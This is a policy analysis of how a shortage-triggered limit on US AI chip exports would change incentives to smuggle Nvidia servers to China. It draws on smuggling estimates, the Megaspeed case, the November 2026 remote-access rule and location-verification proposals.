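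Buyers in Canada or Norway would find it harder to replace Nvidia's fastest chips. During a worldwide shortage, they would probably come back when exports resumed. But they might order more than they needed in case exports were restricted again, or choose a slower chip from a supplier outside American control for work that couldn't be interrupted.

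## How does a shortage trigger change the incentive to smuggle?

A shortage trigger makes smuggling more profitable when demand is strong, because it lowers chip prices at home and raises them abroad. But foreign buyers who expect legal sales to resume within months will pay smugglers much less than Chinese buyers now pay under a lasting ban on Nvidia's fastest chips. Most known smuggling has also diverted chips that were first exported legally to a third country, and a restriction on all foreign buyers would leave fewer of these to divert.

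### The smuggler's calculation

A smuggler buys a server at the home price, pays to move it and sells it abroad. If *s* is the chance that officials seize the server on the way and fine the smuggler, then:

expected profit = (1 − s) × foreign price − home price − cost − s × fine

Suppose the server costs $400,000 at home and sells for $600,000 abroad, moving it costs $50,000, and the fine is $400,000. With no risk of being caught, the smuggler makes $150,000. Each percentage point of that risk, *s*, reduces the expected profit by $10,000, of which $6,000 is lost revenue and $4,000 is the expected fine. Smuggling is therefore profitable on average as long as *s* is below 15 percent.

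Real price gaps have been much wider. In April 2026, Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) reported that a server with eight B300 chips cost about $550,000 in the United States and $1 million in China, up from about $500,000 and 4 million yuan (roughly $590,000) in late 2025. By early December 2026, the Chinese price had reached $3 million, according to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026). *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported asking prices of up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price. That implies an American price of about $570,000 to $680,000. The table uses $600,000 and keeps the $50,000 cost and $400,000 fine from the example.

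| Date | US price | Price in China | Smuggling pays until *s* passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $500,000 | $590,000 | 4% |
| April 2026 | $550,000 | $1,000,000 | 29% |
| Early December 2026 | $600,000 | $3,000,000 | 69% |

These limits are rough. TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* put the American price at only about $400,000, which would make the limit 43 percent. The real penalties are harsher than those in the example. ECRA allows criminal fines of up to $1 million per violation and up to 20 years in prison, so many people would refuse to smuggle even for a large expected profit.

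On the other hand, investigators often discover a sale only after the smuggler has been paid, so the smuggler pays a fine but keeps the revenue. At the December prices, with a 25 percent chance of discovery, the fine would have to exceed $9.4 million per server to eliminate the expected profit.

The reward for smuggling can rise because smuggling has become harder, so a wide price gap doesn't mean that many chips are getting through. According to Pan and colleagues, prices in China rose sharply after American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro in March 2026 and black-market supply dried up. By December, resellers in Shenzhen told reporters that they had no B300 servers left. A shortage trigger would raise the reward without making smuggling harder, so the number of smuggled chips should grow.

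### How a shortage widens the gap

In the earlier example with 1,000 chips, cutting exports by a quarter left the price at $27,100 at home and $40,000 abroad. Eight chips then cost about $217,000 at home and $320,000 abroad. With the same cost and fine as before, smuggling them is profitable as long as *s* is below 7 percent.

If demand grows by half in both markets while output stays the same, both prices and the gap between them rise by half, and the limit rises to 12 percent. If officials respond to the worse shortage by halving exports instead of cutting them by a quarter, the limit rises to 33 percent. They would then have to seize one shipment in three to make smuggling unprofitable, up from one in fourteen.

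A temporary restriction also limits what smugglers can charge, because buyers can rent servers until it ends. In April 2026, renting a B300 server in China cost up to 190,000 yuan a month, or about $28,000. A buyer who expected legal sales to resume in six months could rent until then for about $167,000, and so had no reason to pay a smuggler a higher premium. At that premium, smuggling is profitable until *s* reaches about 10 percent, compared with 29 percent at actual April prices.

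This works only if buyers believe that the restriction will end on time and that they will be able to get chips soon afterwards. Governments have often extended temporary controls, and Nvidia's customers may have to wait another six months. A buyer who expected to wait a total of one year would pay a premium of up to $334,000, which raises the limit to 22 percent.

If the rule covered friendly countries, smugglers would gain potential customers who had never needed them before. Most of these buyers would probably refuse smuggled chips, because a Canadian university or a Norwegian cloud company has a reputation to protect and Nvidia says it gives no service or support for diverted systems. They would be more likely to seek a legal way around the rule, such as renting chips in Ohio.

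### Stockpiling while exports are open

When exports are open, traders can buy chips abroad legally and store them to sell during the next restriction. Suppose a trader in Malaysia buys a server for $400,000, stores it for six months and pays $20,000 in interest. If exports stay open, the server will sell for $360,000, because newer chips will have arrived. If exports are restricted, it will sell for $600,000. Storing it is profitable on average if the chance of a restriction is more than 25 percent, and a published threshold would let the trader see when a restriction was becoming more likely.

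The trader breaks no law by selling the server in a country where it is allowed. Selling it to China would be an illegal reexport, but American customs officers could not inspect the server because it would already be outside the United States. Stored servers also sit unused, which makes a shortage worse.

Shipments have jumped before an expected restriction. Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. The AI diffusion rule was due to take effect that May. The figures don't separate machines for Malaysia's own data centres, which were expanding quickly, from machines for resale.

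### Do legal sales shrink the black market?

Supporters of legal sales argue that Chinese companies won't pay a smuggler for what they can buy openly. If they are right, a shortage rule that allowed exports to China between shortages would take business from smugglers, who might not find it worthwhile to keep a network running only for occasional shortages.

Some of the evidence supports this. When the United States stopped sales of the H20 between April and July 2025, Chinese buyers turned to the black market. The Financial Times found that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips in three months (*Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*). *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, notes that black-market demand seemed to fall after the United States lifted the restriction. Epoch AI could not tell whether demand recovered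 when China then restricted H20 imports.

The next year, a Chinese customs freeze on legal chips contributed to another rise in black-market prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. Even servers with the five-year-old A100 tripled in price, to as much as $82,000.

The most popular smuggled chip during the H20 ban was the B200, which is far faster than the H20. Legal sales of a slow chip therefore replace only part of the smuggling. The January 2026 rule has the same limitation, since it lets exporters apply to sell the H200 but not the B200 or B300. A supply rule that opened sales of the fastest chips would do more to shrink the black market, but it would do so by giving Chinese companies the chips the security controls are meant to deny them.

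Smugglers also get chips from exports made while the shortage rule allows them. In the largest known cases, Nvidia or a server maker sold the chips in the ordinary way to companies in Southeast Asia. If the rule stopped exports to that region as well, smugglers would have to get chips from the American market or from stocks abroad. Smuggling to China could therefore fall during a restriction, even though smugglers would earn more on each server.

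### Estimates of smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China as much computing power as 660,000 H100s, about a third of the country's total for AI. The estimate's 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated that the equivalent of 530,000 H100s had been smuggled into China. It started with criminal charges and news investigations covering the equivalent of about 282,000 H100s, almost nine tenths of which came from two cases, Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. It reduced that figure for allegations that might be false and chips that might not have reached China, then scaled it up for undiscovered cases.

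One estimate, based on sales in China, came to 700,000 chips. It multiplied the number of black-market sellers, between 38 and 150 for 2024, by sales of roughly 200 to 12,000 chips per seller a year, then added chips that bypass these sellers.

Both methods rely partly on the same journalists' reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. The sales method also closely follows an earlier model by CNAS (2025), which estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

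The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI used a middle value of 25 percent, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range of 10 to 80 percent. Each known smuggled chip therefore represents ten smuggled chips at the low end of that range and 1.25 at the high end. These percentages are the chance that someone eventually discovers the trade, which is probably higher than *s*, the chance of seizure before the sale.

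Court cases give firmer evidence, but of smaller numbers. In a case the Justice Department unsealed in December 2025, a Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Based on the plea agreement, Epoch AI counts only 1,776 of those chips as having reached China. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that employees diverted $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, but the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million of them as having reached China. No court has tested these allegations yet.

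C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, counted only chips that appear in documents. It found 50 shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025, and 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutions bought over about six months. These totals are far smaller than Epoch AI's. C4ADS considers its count far too low, because smugglers have a strong reason not to name the chips in their paperwork.

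#### Mismatched trade statistics

In December 2026, Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. At 2 kilowatts a chip, including cooling, that would be about 750,000 chips. Epoch AI's middle estimate was 466,000 physical chips through 2025. SemiAnalysis also found $11 billion of chips in trade statistics for 2026, which would add about 220,000, for a total of about 686,000. The two totals are roughly consistent, though SemiAnalysis's relies on private data that outsiders can't check.

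In public trade statistics, China records 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan records in server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a similar gap for Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

A mismatch between China's import figures and Taiwan's export figures does little on its own to prove smuggling, although Nanos and colleagues call the public figures "infallible". China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it sends the server first. If a Taiwanese factory ships an ordinary office server to Malaysia and a dealer there legally resells it to China, China counts an import from Taiwan and Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia.

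Licensed H200s could create the same mismatch. They pass through the United States for testing, so Taiwan may list the United States as their destination while China lists Taiwan as their origin. Any that entered China as complete servers would have to be subtracted from an estimate of smuggling. Mismatches also have ordinary causes, such as shipments that leave in December and arrive in January, or goods that pass through a free-trade zone without being counted in the local export figures.

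The average price is better evidence. Chinese imports from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit in 2026, even though the customs category includes cheap servers without AI chips. Few machines other than AI servers cost that much. The price doesn't show which chips were inside or whether the seller had a licence. The statistics also leave out any servers smuggled across the border undeclared.

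### Megaspeed and the Huang affair

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes. When Nvidia checked the company's data centres, it counted about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but they may have been in storage or at sites Nvidia hadn't checked, so Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none reached China. C4ADS found that some of the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

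The American investigation began in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected a site in Singapore. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. It has not accused Nvidia or Commerce officials of wrongdoing, but House Democrats want to know whether Nvidia contacted the investigators and whether anyone halted the inquiry.

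A shortage trigger restricts exports when chips are scarce at home, which is often when foreign buyers are short of them too. Legal supply abroad then falls while demand is high, so the gap between domestic and foreign prices is likely to widen. Smugglers profit from that gap, so their incentive should be strongest while the trigger is active and weaken once legal exports resume. Buyers who expect the trigger may stockpile chips legally beforehand, which would reduce their demand for smuggled ones. The effect should be smaller in countries where chip sales are banned regardless of domestic supply, because the trigger doesn't change what buyers there can legally import.

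Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as CEO on 23 November, eleven days after his fall. The vote was unanimous, although the chair had said days earlier that the board did not intend to bring him back (Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). The board said it had heard from senior American officials and was confident that his return "poses no national security risk", according to Ma (2026), in *Nvidia stock soars 30% on Jensen Huang's return as CEO*.

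Nvidia's board had hardly begun its own investigation when Jensen Huang returned as CEO, so his return settles little about what the company knew of Megaspeed's chips. The board gave independent directors oversight of export controls and is hiring a compliance chief who will report to a board committee (GeekRadar's *Nvidia brings Jensen Huang back as CEO while its board investigation continues* (2026)). CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* (2026) reported that Congress is still examining the matter.

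In 2025 Nvidia said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but by April 2026 it was calling unlawful diversion "a recipe for failure" and describing enforcement as "rigorous and effective". Smuggled chips are less useful because large clusters need software updates and repairs, but Chinese buyers were still willing to pay five times the American price for them.

Nvidia's records matter as much as its intentions under a supply rule. If Nvidia couldn't locate 50,000 chips at one large customer, it might also not know whether chips it had sold to American buyers were still in the United States.

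### Lessons from taxes and farm goods

Economists have studied similar calculations by taxpayers. Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo's *Income Tax Evasion* (1972) modelled a taxpayer who weighs the tax saved against the chance of getting caught and the penalty. Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei's *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004) tested how evasion responds to the tax saved by comparing Hong Kong's reported exports to China with China's reported imports, product by product. The gap between the two figures was about 3 percent larger for each extra percentage point of Chinese import tax. The paper used the same kind of mismatch as SemiAnalysis, but more reliably, because it compared many products with different tax rates. A general difference in record-keeping between the two places would not explain why the gap grew with the tax.

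Evasion also depends on who reports the information. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven et al., 2011) analysed audits of about 40,000 Danish taxpayers and found almost no evasion on income that employers and banks report to the tax office, but a lot on income that only the taxpayer reports. A chip rule that relied on the buyer's word would have the same weakness as self-reported income. BIS could instead collect serial numbers from server makers and data centre landlords, who have less to gain from a false report.

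Farm goods offer a closer comparison for a temporary export ban. In *Empirical Effects of Short-Term Export Bans* (2017), Obie Porteous examined maize prices in five countries in eastern and southern Africa. He found that bans did not significantly widen the price gap between the country that imposed them and its neighbours. During a ban, prices in that country were also higher and more volatile than at other times. One explanation is that trade continued informally, at greater cost. But governments tend to impose bans when harvests are poor, which may also explain some of the high prices.

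Ghana controls cocoa exports and sets the price that farmers receive, so smugglers can profit when neighbouring countries pay more. Its cocoa regulator estimated that smugglers took about 160,000 tonnes in the 2023/24 season, roughly a third of the crop.

Chips are easier to control than maize or cocoa in some ways. Few companies make them, each chip has a serial number, and a large buyer needs a data centre, which is hard to hide. But chips are worth far more for their size. In December 2026 the price gap on a single B300 server was larger than the $2.1 million duty on 26,000 tonnes of Russian wheat in the earlier example.

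### Renting chips instead of importing them

A company that can't import chips can rent them abroad. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centres, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2025). They planned to take the finished models home. Renting holds down the price of smuggled servers, because buyers have an alternative.

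The rule of 19 November 2026 restricts this alternative. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It limits a data centre's customers from China and the other restricted countries to a combined 12,000,000 TPP. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres that share work over a network count together towards this limit. A B300 performs 14,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, so its TPP is 56,000 (14,000 × 4), and the limit is equivalent to about 214 B300s, or 27 servers.

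The rule still applies after the chips arrive. If a data centre in Brazil starts with local customers and later rents more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies, it needs a licence for the change. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. BIS decides case by case. It exempts the systems that online shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts.

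The new licence requirements for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries are a response to what the Bureau of Industry and Security called a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The bureau also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls.

One part of the rule leaves Chinese companies with less to rent abroad, so they will pay more for smuggled servers, but the licences for the five countries make it harder for smugglers to obtain those servers. 方 reported that B300 rents in China rose by almost 10 percent from mid-November, while American rents fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19. Smuggled servers also became more expensive, but Downing had reported most of that increase before the rule.

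The November rule would make a supply rule easier to run. BIS already reviews licences for five countries that many chips pass through, so it could add supply conditions to those reviews without setting up a new system. Its power over later changes of use would also help, because under a supply rule BIS would have to consider who uses a chip after export. The exemption for companies with an American headquarters or parent would fit a rule based on ownership, but BIS would have to remove it if the rule were meant to protect customers in the United States.

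The rule doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, so customs inspections and export licences wouldn't stop foreign customers from renting them during a shortage.

### Chips that report their location

The Chip Security Act, reportedly part of the negotiated defence bill for fiscal 2027, would help officials find chips after export. The version introduced in May 2025 would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced chips have a location-checking mechanism before they are exported. Exporters would have to report any chip that turned up in an unauthorised place or showed signs of tampering.

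Timing a chip's reply to a message can show roughly where the chip is. A trusted computer in Singapore sends a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the computer times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the exchange takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The nearest part of China is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be in China. A slow reply shows much less, because the delay may be due to distance or to a congested network.

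The method doesn't need satellite positioning, which works poorly inside a data centre. But it can't find a chip that is switched off or disconnected, and older chips may not support it. It also depends on keeping the secret key inside the chip.

Nvidia has opposed any feature that would let someone disable a chip remotely, arguing that hackers could exploit it. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned the company over suspected tracking and shutdown features in the H20. A chip can check its location without having a shutdown feature, but foreign customers may not trust that it lacks one. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that could check a chip's location.

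Location checks would reduce smuggling mainly by making later discovery more likely. At the December 2026 prices, if the chance of discovery rose from 25 to 90 percent, the fine needed to remove the profit would fall from $9.4 million to $2.6 million per server. That is still a large fine, and officials could collect it only from smugglers they could reach.

A supply rule could use the same location checks on chips sold at home. BIS could confirm that chips counted as domestic supply were still in the United States, and that buyers who received priority during a shortage hadn't resold them abroad. The bill was written for exports, so Congress would have to extend the requirement to domestic sales. The checks would also reveal when stockpiled chips had left a third country, but only after someone switched them on. They couldn't identify who was using a chip remotely, so they wouldn't detect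 a company in Shanghai using one in Ohio.
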